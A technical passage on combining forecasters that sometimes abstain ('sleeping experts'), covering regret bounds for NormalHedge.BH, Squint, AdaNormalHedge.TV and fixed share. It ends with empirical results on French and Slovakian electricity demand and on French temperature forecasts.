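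Neither measure is always smaller. In three constructed records of 201 rounds, Freund, Harvey and colleagues computed both for NormalHedge.BH:

| | Combiner's weights | Curvature weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters alternate, 100 match the combination | 49.5 | 1.0 |
| One permanent leader, 100 always behind | 0.01 | 198 |
| One leader, 100 that repeatedly catch up | 19.5 | 88 |

A refined version of their theorem leaves out forecasters that are behind the combination until they catch up, which lowers the second row to 0.01 and the third to 40.

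### The link to Squint

The potential of NormalHedge.BH is an average over learning rates. For every $R$ and $\tau$,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\sqrt2\,\eta R - \eta^2\tau}\,d\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\tau}}\;e^{R^2/2\tau}.$$

The expression inside the integral is the same as Squint's, apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the shared clock. So NormalHedge.BH is a version of Squint that gives equal prior weight to every learning rate from minus infinity to infinity, while the original Squint only uses rates from 0 to 1/2. Negative rates give more weight to forecasters that do worse than the combination, so the rule has to treat negative regrets as 0.

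*A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) reaches a similar result by keeping Squint's potential and replacing the separate sums of squares with a shared one, also weighted by curvature. The proof changes by only a few lines, and the bound is Squint's with the shared $V_T$ in place of $V_T(i)$. The variant has no large starting value, but each round's variance depends on weights that depend on that variance, so the program has to find it by a numerical search.

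NormalHedge.BH and Squint can still behave differently. In one of Freund, Harvey and colleagues' examples, forecaster 1 has no loss for 20 rounds while forecaster 2 has a total loss of 5. For the next 40 rounds, forecaster 2 has no loss and forecaster 1 has a loss of 1 per round. NormalHedge.BH puts all its weight on forecaster 2 from round 27 and ends with a regret of 0.75, or just under 1 if there are a hundred copies of forecaster 1. Squint switches later. With the copies it switches much later, because they hold 100/101 of the prior weight. The example suits a rule that drops forecasters as soon as they fall behind, but a record in which the lead kept changing could favour Squint.

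### Sleepers under the 2026 bounds

Both of these 2026 papers assume that every forecaster has a loss in every round, and neither includes a result for sleepers. The filling rule assigns sleepers the combiner's average loss, which lies between the losses of the awake forecasters. The filled-in losses therefore stay within the range that the theorems assume, and both bounds apply to awake-round regret.

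The result is weaker than it looks, because all forecasters share $V_T$. This shared sum keeps growing while a forecaster sleeps, as long as the others disagree with the combination, whereas the forecaster's own sum of squares would not. Sleepers lower the shared sum a little, since they count in the average with a difference of zero. Both rules also need the full list of forecasters from the start, including those that haven't appeared yet, because the shared variance is an average over all of them.

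Keeping a separate record for each forecaster avoids both problems. *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (2017) gives each forecaster an imaginary gambler who bets that it will beat the combination, and uses the gambler's wealth as the potential. Only rounds when the forecaster is awake count. The bound grows with the number of these rounds, regardless of the size of the differences between the forecaster and the combination.

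The table uses the two records from the comparison of learning rates, with 20 forecasters. In the first, the forecaster is awake for 50 of 1,000 rounds, with differences of up to 1. In the second, it is awake for 5,000 of 100,000 rounds, with differences of up to 0.1. For the shared bounds, we assume the other forecasters differ by the same amounts in every round, so $V_T$ reaches 1,000 in both records.

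| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regret possible | 50 | 500 |
| ML-Poly | 90 | 113 |
| AdaNormalHedge | 29 | 95 |
| Coin betting with awake-round clocks | 26 | 297 |
| Luo's variant of Squint, with the filling rule | 215 | 224 |
| NormalHedge.BH, with the filling rule | 454 | 454 |

The new bounds are no improvement for a forecaster that is rarely awake. AdaNormalHedge has a useful bound in both records, but Squint with a list of halved rates has a much lower bound of 36 in the long record.

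### The price of having no parameters

*A Note on How to Remove the ln ln T Term* (Orabona, 2026) defines a parameter-free method as one whose regret is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, against every mixture of forecasters at once. Such methods can have larger regret bounds than exponential weights, which is easiest to see for a forecaster that is always awake. With 20 forecasters, 1,000 rounds and differences as large as 1, exponential weights has a bound of 39 with the best learning rate and about 77 with a rate that falls over time. AdaNormalHedge's bound is 129 and Squint's is 215.

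Most of AdaNormalHedge's extra factor of 3.3 comes from the constant 3 in its bound, where the tuned rule's bound has 1/2. The term $\ln B$, which grows like $\ln\ln T$, accounts for only a factor of 1.4. Luo and Schapire treat such terms as nearly constant, noting that $\ln\ln T$ stays below 4 even if $T$ is the age of the universe in microseconds.

Orabona removes that term from Squint's bound by putting more prior weight on learning rates near zero, using a bell curve that narrows as the planned record gets longer. The bound becomes $\sqrt{8T(\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,q) + \ln 2)}$, or 172 in the example. But it depends on $T$ instead of the sum of squared differences, so it no longer shrinks when the differences are small. The user must also know $T$ or restart the rule in periods of doubling length. Orabona points out that the new bound is not always better than the original.

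Part of the cost is unavoidable. Freund, Harvey and colleagues prove that if the losses are random coin flips of size $\sigma_t$ in round $t$, then for any method and any $\varepsilon$ below 1/40 there is a record with a quantile regret of at least

$$\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)} - 6\Big)\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \sigma_t^2}.$$

So no method can avoid growth of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ when there are enough forecasters. The result has little practical relevance for a forecasting office, because the expression in brackets is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 66 million, and the proof uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ forecasters.

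The guarantees of AdaNormalHedge and both versions of Squint still depend on knowing the largest possible loss.

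## Following the best forecaster in each period

The guarantees so far compare the combiner with a forecaster over all the rounds when that forecaster was awake. They are of little use when a forecaster is good for one season but keeps forecasting all year. Suppose W has a loss of 0.2 on each of 180 winter days and 0.4 on each of 180 summer days, and S has the reverse. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 soon puts nearly all its weight on W, and its weighted average loss, summed over the winter, is only 0.7 more than W's total. When summer starts, W's total loss is 36 lower than S's. S gains 0.2 a day, so it draws level only on the last day of summer. Over the summer, the combiner's total loss is 35.4 more than S's, out of a possible 36.

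Regret over the year is 0.1 against each forecaster, well within the usual bound. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because the two weights are equal only when the two total losses are equal, whatever the learning rate.

### Regret over every stretch

Interval regret counts only the rounds from $s$ to $e$ in which forecaster $i$ was awake:

$$R_{[s,e]}(i) = \sum_{t=s,\; i \in E_t}^{e} \big[\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t},y_t)\big].$$

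The aim is to keep interval regret small for every forecaster and every start and end time at once, so nobody has to say in advance when the seasons change. Luo and Schapire trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Elad Hazan and C. Seshadhri. A related goal, sliding-window regret, covers only the last $W$ rounds for one fixed $W$. As *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) explains, interval regret has no fixed length, so a bound on it applies to windows of every length.

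If regret over any stretch of length $n$ is at most $c\sqrt n$, and a record of length $T$ splits into $K$ equal periods with a different best forecaster in each, then the total regret against that sequence of forecasters is at most $K \cdot c\sqrt{T/K} = c\sqrt{KT}$.

### Copies that wake on a given date

A rule for sleeping forecasters can provide this guarantee without modification. For every forecaster $i$ and every round $s$, create a copy $(s,i)$ that sleeps until round $s$ and then gives the same forecasts as $i$, sleeping whenever $i$ sleeps. The regret against that copy over its awake rounds through round $e$ is exactly $R_{[s,e]}(i)$.

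With 3 forecasters and 100 rounds, there are 5,050 stretches and 15,150 forecaster-stretch pairs. The combiner needs only 300 copies, one per forecaster and starting round, because a copy that wakes in round 51, for example, covers every stretch starting there, whatever its end. In round $t$ the combiner has $3t$ awake copies, and a forecaster's weight is the sum of the weights of its awake copies.

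Luo and Schapire run AdaNormalHedge on these copies, with a prior weight proportional to $1/s^2$, and call the result AdaNormalHedge.TV, for "time-varying". Forecaster $i$'s weight in round $t$ is

$$p_{i,t} \propto \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{1}{s^2}\; w\big(R_{[s,t-1]}(i),\, C_{[s,t-1]}(i)\big),$$

where $w$ is AdaNormalHedge's weight function and $C$ is the sum of the absolute differences over the stretch.

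In AdaNormalHedge's bound, a forecaster's prior weight $q$ enters through $\ln(1/q)$. The numbers $1/s^2$ add up to $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$ over all $s$, so the copy $(s,i)$ has $q = 1/(1.645\,N s^2)$, and

$$R_{[s,e]}(i) \le \sqrt{3\,C_{[s,e]}(i)\,\big(\ln N + 2\ln s + 0.5 + \ln B\big)}, \qquad B = \tfrac52 + \tfrac32\ln(1+e).$$

Since $C$ is at most the length of the stretch, regret grows with the square root of that length, times a logarithm of the start date.

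The choice of prior decides which stretches get the better bounds. With losses between 0 and 1, 3 forecasters and 100 rounds:

| Prior weight of a copy starting at $s$ | Bound for rounds 1–100 | Bound for rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| No copies (plain AdaNormalHedge) | 32 | none |
| Proportional to $1/s^2$ | 34 | 42 |
| Proportional to $1/s$ | 39 | 37 |
| Equal | 49 | 35 |

The $1/s^2$ prior barely raises the bound for the whole record, but its bound for the 50 rounds of the second half is 42, which guarantees little because regret there can't exceed 50. If one forecaster's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least $\alpha$ throughout a period, the regret over that period stays below a constant multiple of $\ln(Ns)/\alpha$, however long it lasts.

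Equal priors would also give the newest copies a lot of influence, because AdaNormalHedge tends to favour forecasters with short records. In round 100 the $1/s^2$ prior divides the newest copy's weight by 10,000.

### Fewer copies

The number of copies grows every round. Eleven forecasters with half-hourly data have almost two million copies after ten years, and the program has to update all of them each half hour.

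In 2015 Amit Daniely, Alon Gonen and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a sparser set of stretches, the geometric intervals. Their lengths are powers of two, and the intervals of length $2^k$ start at the multiples of $2^k$. Each copy is awake for only one interval. Round 100 lies in seven of them: 100 alone, 100–101, 100–103, 96–103, 96–111, 96–127 and 64–127. Three forecasters therefore have 21 awake copies in round 100 instead of 300, and over the whole record the program makes 1,740 weight updates instead of 15,150.

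Any other stretch can be split into a chain of these intervals. For example, rounds 51–100 split into 51, 52–55, 56–63, 64–95, 96–99 and 100. The lengths at least double up to the longest piece and then at least halve. If regret on each piece is proportional to the square root of its length, the total here is 14.5 units, compared with $\sqrt{50} = 7.1$ for a single copy that covers the whole stretch. Using only these intervals therefore increases regret by a constant factor, plus whatever logarithms the weighting rule adds.

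Luo and Schapire note that a similar thinning technique reduces their method's work per round from order $Nt$ to order $N\ln t$, but multiplies the regret by the square root of the logarithm of the stretch's length. The coin-betting rule in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* has a smaller regret bound than earlier methods with the same computing time. The improvement is a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$, or about 3.4 at 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

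These results require the combiner to observe the loss of every awake forecaster. Daniely and colleagues proved that if it observes only one loss per round, its worst-case regret over a stretch must grow almost in proportion to the stretch's length. If it keeps observing only the forecaster it currently favours, it cannot detect that another has improved. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that observing two losses per round is enough to restore growth with the square root of the length.

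### Gradual change

Forecasters rarely swap places overnight, and the best benchmark may be a mixture that drifts. Luo and Schapire proved that interval regret covers this too. Let $u_t$ be the benchmark's weights in round $t$, and let

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(u_{t,i} - u_{t-1,i},\, 0), \qquad u_0 = 0,$$

which adds up every increase in weight. A fixed mixture has $V = 1$ and a sequence of $K$ forecasters has $V = K$. If regret over every stretch is at most $\sqrt{An}$, where $n$ is its length and $A$ is a constant, then regret against the changing mixture is at most $\sqrt{AVT}$.

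The proof splits the mixture into layers, each following one forecaster over one stretch of time. For example, a benchmark that keeps half its weight on W all year and moves the other half from W to S at midsummer has three layers, each of weight one half. One follows W for the whole year, one follows W until midsummer, and one follows S afterwards. The layers' weights add up to 1.5, which is $V$. A slow handover has the same $V$ as a sudden one, so the bound is no worse for gradual change.

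### Fixed share

An older method needs just one weight per forecaster. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed share (1998) updates the weights as exponential weights does, then takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each weight and divides the sum equally among all $N$ forecasters. No weight can fall below $\alpha/N$ of the total, so a forecaster that has done badly for months can regain weight quickly if it improves.

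The rule is equivalent to exponential weights over sequences of forecasters. For 3 forecasters and 100 rounds there are $3^{100}$ sequences, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Give each one a prior weight by imagining that it starts with a random forecaster and, in each later round, picks a new one at random with probability $\alpha$. A sequence with $m$ switches then has a prior weight of at least

$$\frac1N\Big(\frac{\alpha}{N}\Big)^{m}(1-\alpha)^{T-m-1}.$$

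Under this prior, the total weight of the sequences that end at forecaster $i$ follows the fixed-share update, so $N$ numbers do the work of $N^T$. The logarithm of the prior weight gives the bound that Devaine and colleagues state for losses between 0 and $L$:

$$\frac{m+1}{\eta}\ln N + \frac1\eta\ln\frac{1}{\alpha^m(1-\alpha)^{T-m-1}} + \frac{\eta L^2T}{8}.$$

Consider 20 forecasters, 1,000 rounds, losses between 0 and 1 and nine switches. The best settings give a regret bound of 202, compared with 39 for a single best forecaster. For mixable losses the last term disappears, and *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* gives regret of order $m\ln(NT)$ instead of $\sqrt{Tm\ln(NT)}$. In the same example, the bound is 81 under the logarithmic score and 41 under the Brier score.

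The user has to choose both $\alpha$ and $\eta$, and the best $\alpha$ is $m/(T-1)$, which depends on the unknown number of switches. In Luo and Schapire's comparison, when these quantities are unknown, the fixed share bound for a stretch of rounds grows with the square root of the round number at which the stretch ends, not of its length. For 100 rounds ending in round 10,000, the bound is at least 100 before any logarithmic factor, so it guarantees nothing. AdaNormalHedge.TV avoids this problem.

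For mixable losses, an easy remedy is to let $\alpha$ fall as $1/t$, as Mourtada and Maillard do. This doesn't require knowing the number of switches in advance, and in the example it makes the bound under the logarithmic score at most 99.

### Fixed share with sleepers

Devaine and colleagues adapted fixed share to forecasters that sleep, with the goal of competing with sequences that always follow someone awake. Each round has three steps:

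1. Forecast with the weighted average of those awake.
2. Multiply each awake forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$.
3. Look at who is awake in the next round. Split the weight of everyone who has just fallen asleep equally among them. Do the same with a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight of those who stay awake.

On the four-round table of losses, with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shares of the forecast are:

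| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | asleep |
| Round 2 | 0.522 | 0.478 | asleep |
| Round 3 | asleep | 0.715 | 0.285 |
| Round 4 | 0.033 | 0.639 | 0.328 |

A had the largest share in round 2 but re-enters with $\alpha/3$, the smallest share a forecaster can have. The specialist rule would have given it 0.350. A lost its record by sleeping for one round, and B holds most of the weight partly because it received half of A's share.

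In the benchmark, a sequence that follows one forecaster has to switch away when that forecaster falls asleep and switch back when it wakes, and each switch adds about $(\ln N + \ln(1/\alpha))/\eta$ to the bound. Following a forecaster that sleeps every weekend takes 104 switches a year. The rule is therefore better suited to forecasters that sleep for a whole season than to ones with frequent short gaps. Copies that wake on a date avoid this problem because they keep their weight while the forecaster sleeps.

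An office could also choose which forecasters sleep. Pfitzner and colleagues observe that awake-round regret would become regret in a changing environment if the best forecaster were awake in every round. But they call this almost impossible, because someone would have to know the best forecaster in advance.

### Sliding windows and the cost in steady times

The simplest way to follow changes is to run exponential weights on the losses of the last $W$ rounds and ignore the rest. Here is the extra loss over each season's best forecaster in the example of W and S, with a learning rate of 1 throughout:

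| Rule | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, full record | 0.7 | 35.4 |
| Fixed share, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Exponential weights, last 30 days | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both alternatives put half their weight on S about 15 days into summer. The window comes out slightly ahead, but only because the losses in this example never fluctuate. Suppose instead that one forecaster is better by 0.02 a day on average and the daily difference varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 30 days, the better forecaster leads by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the worse one is ahead about 36% of the time. Over 360 days, the worse one is ahead only 10% of the time. A 30-day window keeps favoring the worse forecaster about 36% of the time, however long conditions stay the same.

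Fixed share has a similar drawback. With two forecasters and $\alpha = 0.01$, one can never have more than 199 times the other's weight, which at a learning rate of 1 corresponds to a lead of 5.3 points. Any larger lead is lost. In the steady winter, the worse forecaster always keeps 2.7% of the weight.

The bounds also show a penalty for preparing for switches that don't happen. With 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, fixed share tuned for nine switches has a bound of 116 if no switch happens, three times that of a rule tuned for steady conditions. Under the logarithmic score, letting $\alpha$ fall as $1/t$ raises the bound without switches from 3.0 to 9.9. AdaNormalHedge.TV has the smallest penalty, with a bound of 34 for 100 rounds compared with 32 for plain AdaNormalHedge, but even the plain version has a larger bound than a well-tuned rule.

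### Forecasters that join late

Under the regret-weighted rule, a new weather model can get too much weight on its first day, and the filling rule can't extend fixed share to forecasters that haven't arrived yet.

Mourtada and Maillard solve both problems with what they call the muting trick. They choose the prior over sequences so that no sequence follows a forecaster before it joins, rather than assigning a missing forecaster the combined forecast. In the simplest version, when the number of forecasters goes from $M$ to $M'$, each newcomer gets a weight of $1/M'$ and everyone else's weight shrinks by the factor $M/M'$. For example, an eleventh forecaster starts with a weight of $1/11$, however badly the first ten have done.

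Adding the sharing step with $\alpha = 1/t$ gives a rule that can also return to older forecasters. For exp-concave losses, its regret against a sequence with $k$ switches, $k_1$ of them to forecasters that were already there, is at most

$$\frac1\eta\Big[(k+1)\ln M_T + (k_1+1)\ln T\Big],$$

where $M_T$ is the final number of forecasters. Under the logarithmic score, with 20 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, a switch to a newcomer adds 3.0 and a switch to an incumbent adds 9.9. The incumbent costs more because the change could come in any round, whereas a newcomer gets its weight on the day it arrives.

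Giving every forecaster the same prior weight is risky, because if a thousand variants of one model joined ten regulars, they would get 99% of the weight. Giving each newcomer a prior weight of $1/(\tau m)$ avoids this, where $\tau$ is the round in which it joins and $m$ is the number that join with it. If the thousand arrive in round 500, they share about 0.2% of the weight. The regret bound against any one of them, over the rounds in which it is active, is $\big(\ln m + \ln\tau + \ln(1+\ln T)\big)/\eta$, or 15.2 under the logarithmic score for $T = 1{,}000$. It doesn't depend on how many forecasters join later.

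In a very large pool, the best sequence of forecasters may keep returning to a few members. For this case, Mourtada and Maillard also have a rule that lets a forecaster's copies sleep and keep their weight. Its bound includes a penalty for choosing from the whole pool once for each member of the small group, instead of once for every switch. For a year of daily forecasts with eleven switches between two forecasters, chosen from a pool of a thousand, the bound under the logarithmic score is 155 with this rule and 154 without it. With a pool of a million, the rule lowers the bound from 237 to 169.

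*Regret Minimization With a Crowd of Awakening Experts*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studies an extreme case of this growth, in which one new expert arrives every round and stays forever, as when a platform chooses which user review to highlight. A method that is slow to switch to newcomers has strong guarantees if experts behave consistently, but the problem is fundamentally harder if their quality can change unpredictably.

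The problem can be much harder when the benchmark is the best ranking, as a coin-tossing example shows. Suppose a new expert arrives each round, and a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's loss in each round to 0 or 1. No combiner can expect a loss below 0.5 per round. In hindsight, though, we can rank the experts whose loss was 0 in the round they arrived above all the others, with the most recent first. In about half of the rounds, the newest expert is at the top of this ranking and has a loss of 0. In the other half, the ranking follows an earlier expert, whose loss is 0.5 on average. The ranking's loss is therefore about 0.25 per round, so the regret of any combiner is at least about $T/4$ in expectation.

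This can't happen with consistent experts, because one lucky first round doesn't change how good an expert is. It also doesn't happen under awake-round regret, which stays of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ even with $T$ experts, as long as the combiner sees all the losses. The difficulty arises because the benchmark can move to a newcomer in every round. In *Online Learning with Stochastically Partitioning Experts*, Datta, Moharir and Champati (2025) study a middle case in which new experts appear through a random process while an opponent chooses the losses.

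### Groups instead of periods

The same construction works for groups of rounds other than stretches of time. For example, an office may want its forecasts to be good on frosty days, on the coast and at weekends, and these groups overlap. We make a copy $(f,g)$ of each forecaster $f$ for each group $g$, awake only in rounds that belong to $g$. Awake-round regret against $(f,g)$ is then regret against $f$ within the group. With 20 forecasters and 10 groups there are 200 copies, which raises the logarithm in the bounds from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$.

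Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris used sleeping experts in this way in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019), where the groups are groups of people. Treating each combination of memberships as a separate problem would leave very few cases for most combinations, because ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 of them.

Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu applied the idea to ordinary machine learning, where all $n$ cases are available from the start and the aim is one predictor for new cases. They go through the data in any order and run a sleeping-expert rule on the copies, keeping the weights from every round. For a new case, they restrict each round's weights to the groups that contain the case, average them over the rounds, and draw a predictor at random using the resulting probabilities.

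The excess risk on a group is the predictor's expected loss there minus that of the best available forecaster for the group. With high probability it is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(FG)}{n\,P(g)}},$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the numbers of forecasters and groups and $P(g)$ is the chance that a case falls in group $g$. For 10,000 cases and a group with 5% of them, this is about 0.10, leaving out constants. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* includes a proof that the dependence on the number of groups can't be improved in general.

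The same paper's main result is a condition under which the square root disappears and the figure falls to about 0.01. Let $D$ be the loss of a weighted combination of the copies minus the loss of the group's best forecaster. The condition is that, for every choice of weights, the average of $D^2$ over the group is at most $\gamma$ times the average of $D$. A rule with a second-order bound such as Adapt-ML-Prod's then has regret $R$ of at most about $C\sqrt{\gamma R} + C^2$, where $C^2$ is of order $\ln(FG)$ apart from a very slowly growing term. Solving for $R$ gives a limit of order $(\gamma+1)C^2$, which barely grows with the number of cases. Dividing by the $nP(g)$ cases in the group gives the fast rate.

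Three situations satisfy the condition:

- If some forecaster is perfect on the group, $\gamma = 1$.
- For yes/no classification, if the forecasters include the best possible classifier for the group, and the chance of "yes" is always at least $\beta$ away from one half, $\gamma = 1/(2\beta)$. A margin of 0.25 gives $\gamma = 2$.
- If the group's best forecaster is better than every other by at least $\delta$ in each region where all cases belong to the same groups, $\gamma = 1/\delta$.

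The same predictor achieves the fast rate on groups that satisfy the condition and the slow rate on the others, so nobody has to check which groups qualify. Tosh and Hsu got the fast rate only for groups with a perfect forecaster, and they needed a different algorithm for it.

The last condition is demanding because the gap has to exist in every region, not just over the group as a whole. The paper constructs problems in which each group's best forecaster has such an overall gap, and the inequality between $D^2$ and $D$ holds for each forecaster individually, with $\gamma = 6$. Yet for every learning method and every sample size, one of these problems leaves some group with an excess risk of at least $1/(14\sqrt{nP(g)})$, with a probability of at least 0.28. Because the groups overlap, a combination can use different forecasters in different parts of a group, and so do better than the group's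 best forecaster in one part and worse in another. The average of $D$ can then be close to zero while the average of $D^2$ stays large, so the argument for the fast rate fails.

Groups and periods can also be combined. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) does this for calibration, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The goal is calibration in every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole record. The method uses sleeping experts to track the bias of the forecasts at each probability level in each stretch, and draws on AdaNormalHedge for the weighting. The calibration error over a stretch shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the stretch's length.

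## Results on electricity demand and temperature

The bounds limit how badly a combination can do, but they don't show whether it beats a plain average. Two studies tested this on real data with sleeping forecasters. Devaine and colleagues, who studied electricity demand, knew in advance when each forecaster should sleep, while Pfitzner and colleagues, who studied temperature, had to predict it.

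### Two electricity records

The Slovakian data come from the local branch of EDF, the French electricity company, and contain hourly forecasts from 35 forecasters for 2005 to 2007. Devaine's group had no information about how these forecasters worked or why they abstained. They combined the forecasts for each hour of the day separately and reported results only for 11:00 to noon, which gives 1,095 rounds. Median demand in that hour was 703 megawatts (MW).

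The French record covers half-hourly national demand, with a median of 56,330 MW. Here the group knew how all 24 forecasters worked. They built them on data from September 2002 to August 2007 and tested them on the following twelve months:

| Forecasters | Method | Asleep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | EDF's regression model and two variants | Never |
| 12 | The same model with other assumptions about heating | All summer, when they would repeat the first three |
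| 8 | Additive models, which sum a smooth curve for each influence on demand | Periods when EDF's staff expect them to do badly, such as around public holidays |
| 1 | Comparison with past days that had similar demand curves | Never |

The group excluded 46 of the 366 test days (public holidays and the days on either side, clock changes, and 21 December to 4 January), which left 15,360 rounds. The French errors below therefore describe ordinary days and leave out holidays, which are hard to forecast.

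EDF needs forecasts at noon for the next 48 half-hours, so they all use the weights as they stood at noon, rescaled whenever the set of active forecasters changes. The weighting rules still update on every half-hour of data, so the weights used are missing at most the 47 most recent losses.

### Benchmarks when forecasters skip rounds

The study reports root mean squared errors. For a single forecaster, this covers only its awake rounds. For a fixed mixture with weights $u$, each round counts in proportion to the awake weight $u(E_t)$, as in the regret against a mixture:

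$$\mathrm{RMSE}(u) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t u(E_t)\,\hat\ell_t(u)}{\sum_t u(E_t)}},$$

where $\hat\ell_t(u)$ is the squared error of the mixture's average forecast.

With this formula, the error of the plain average depends on how much each round counts. In Slovakia, the average of the awake forecasters has an error of 31.1 MW if every round counts equally, but 30.7 MW if rounds with more awake forecasters count more. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the Slovakian forecasters must have abstained more often on difficult days. In France, the error rises from 724 MW with equal weights to 748 MW when rounds with more awake forecasters count more, because more forecasters were awake in the harder periods.

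As in the four-round table, a forecaster's error depends partly on how hard its awake rounds were. The study's best single forecaster has an error of 30.4 MW in Slovakia, which seems to beat the plain average, but the two errors cover different days unless that forecaster never slept. The paper doesn't report each forecaster's regret over its awake rounds, and an office that repeats the exercise should.

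Some of the hindsight benchmarks are unattainable. The 1,095 Slovakian days included 74 different line-ups of active forecasters, and choosing the best mixture for each would have given an error of 24.5 MW. But a line-up lasted only 15 days on average, and a mixture of up to 35 forecasters fitted to so few days mostly fits noise. Picking the best forecaster every day would have given an error of 9.4 MW, which no method could achieve without seeing the outcomes.

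### Errors with and without hindsight

Each rule has a learning rate to set, and fixed share also has a switching rate. The group first found the best constant settings in hindsight. They then tuned the settings online with the list method described earlier. Only the second set of results was achievable at the time. All errors are in MW:

| | Slovakia, hindsight | Slovakia, online | France, hindsight | France, online |
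|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of those awake | | 31.1 | | 724 |
| Best single forecaster (its awake rounds) | 30.4 | | 782 | |
| Best fixed mixture | 29.2 | | 683 | |
| Regret-weighted rule | 30.5 | 30.7 | 718 | 724 |
| Regret-weighted rule, slope losses | 28.2 | 28.4 | 629 | 640 |
| Specialist rule, slope losses | 28.2 | not reported | 631 | 640 |
| Fixed share | 27.0 | 27.8 | 632 | 658 |
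| Fixed share, slope losses | 27.2 | 28.5 | 598 | 623 |

Without slope losses, the regret-weighted rule was hardly better than the plain average in Slovakia and no better in France. It is designed to match the best single forecaster, which in France was worse than the average. Slope losses let the rule compete with mixtures of forecasters and cut the error by 9% in Slovakia and 12% in France compared with the plain average.

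Online tuning also changed the ranking in Slovakia. With slope losses and settings tuned in hindsight, fixed share beat the regret-weighted rule by 1.0 MW. With online tuning it was 0.1 MW worse, because it had two settings to learn instead of one. In France fixed share kept its lead, but its error rose by 4%. Comparisons that only use hindsight tuning favour rules with more settings.

The rates that theory recommends also did badly in France. They were about $10^{-6}$, which gave an error of 724 MW, the same as the plain average. The best rates for slope losses were thousands of times higher. For the French data, the group no longer fixed the list of rates in advance. They started with a single rate of 1, and whenever the best rate so far was at one end of the list, they added three more beyond it, each double or half the one before. For the regret-weighted rule with slope losses, the resulting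 error was only 11 MW higher than with the best rate in hindsight.

They also tried unequal prior weights, giving each of the three types of French model a third of the total so that the fifteen versions of EDF's regression didn't dominate. This cut the online error of the regret-weighted rule from 724 to 696 MW, but made no real difference with slope losses (640 and 644 MW).

The paper's conclusion reports that the best rules improve on the best fixed mixture by about 5% in Slovakia and 15% in France. The Slovakian figure matches the online results, but the French gain is 9% in the online results and 12% in the hindsight results. The 15% seems to be based on the 696 MW error given in the text for the best mixture, whereas the paper's table of benchmarks lists 683 MW.

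### Large errors

A rule with a lower average error can still make occasional very large errors, which matter more to a grid operator than the average. Devaine's group therefore split the French results by half-hour of the day. The regret-weighted rule with slope losses was at least as accurate as the best fixed mixture in every one of the 48 half-hours. The median, 75% quantile and 90% quantile of its absolute errors also showed that its lower average error didn't come with a few very bad forecasts.

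Fixed share was clearly better than the best mixture between noon and 21:00 but slightly worse between 6:00 and noon. It updates its weights once a day, at noon, so they are most of a day old by the next morning. Updating this rarely reduces the gain from a rule that reacts quickly. The group suggested an extra update around midnight.

### Waking a forecaster by prediction

Temperature forecasters have no such timetable. Four of the eleven forecasts in the French study are deliberately biased. The 10% and 30% quantiles of the set of model runs are usually too cold, and the 70% and 90% quantiles are usually too warm. In a sudden cold spell, though, the 10% quantile may be the only forecast that is about right, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. A human forecaster could guess, but Météo-France runs a combination four times a day for more than 2,500 stations and 32 lead times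 (the number of hours ahead). That is over 320,000 combinations a day, too many for a person to judge.

Pfitzner and colleagues used boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For each station and lead time, every round works like this:

1. Train the trees on all earlier rounds to predict the error of a combination that leaves out the four biased forecasts. Rounds with errors above the threshold count double.
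2. If the predicted error is at least +0.5°C (too warm), wake the 10% and 30% quantiles.
3. If it is −0.5°C or lower (too cold), wake the 70% and 90% quantiles.
4. Otherwise, let all four sleep. The other seven forecasts are always awake.
5. Combine the awake forecasts by Bernstein Online Aggregation, with the filling rule for sleepers.

During the first 100 rounds, all four biased forecasts sleep because there is too little training data. The trees use information a human forecaster would look at in the morning, such as how much the forecasts disagree and how far each was from the first temperature observed after the weather models started their run.

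The theory allows a learned schedule, since awake-round regret bounds hold for any pattern of absences that is fixed before the outcome. If the trees wake the 10% quantile on the wrong days, it does badly while awake and soon loses its weight, which protects the combination. But if they fail to wake it on a cold day, that day doesn't count towards its regret, so no bound covers the missed opportunity.

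### What the learned rule achieved

The test covered 594 series, one for each combination of 33 stations and 18 lead times, with 1,253 rounds per series from March 2020 to September 2023. The baseline was the same rule with all eleven forecasts awake in every round.

| | Root mean squared error (°C) | 95% quantile of absolute error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts always awake | 1.24 | 2.53 |
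| Biased forecasts woken by prediction | 1.21 | 2.46 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 | 2.50 |

The improvement from 1.24 to 1.21 is small, but the rule was already good, and it now beat the best fixed mixture, which it had not done when all the forecasters were awake. The gains were larger in difficult situations. For observations between −1 and +1°C in November and December, when forecasters have to decide between rain and snow, the error fell from 1.45 to 1.29°C. At Chamonix, in the Alps, the 48-hour error fell from 1.68 to 1.54°C.

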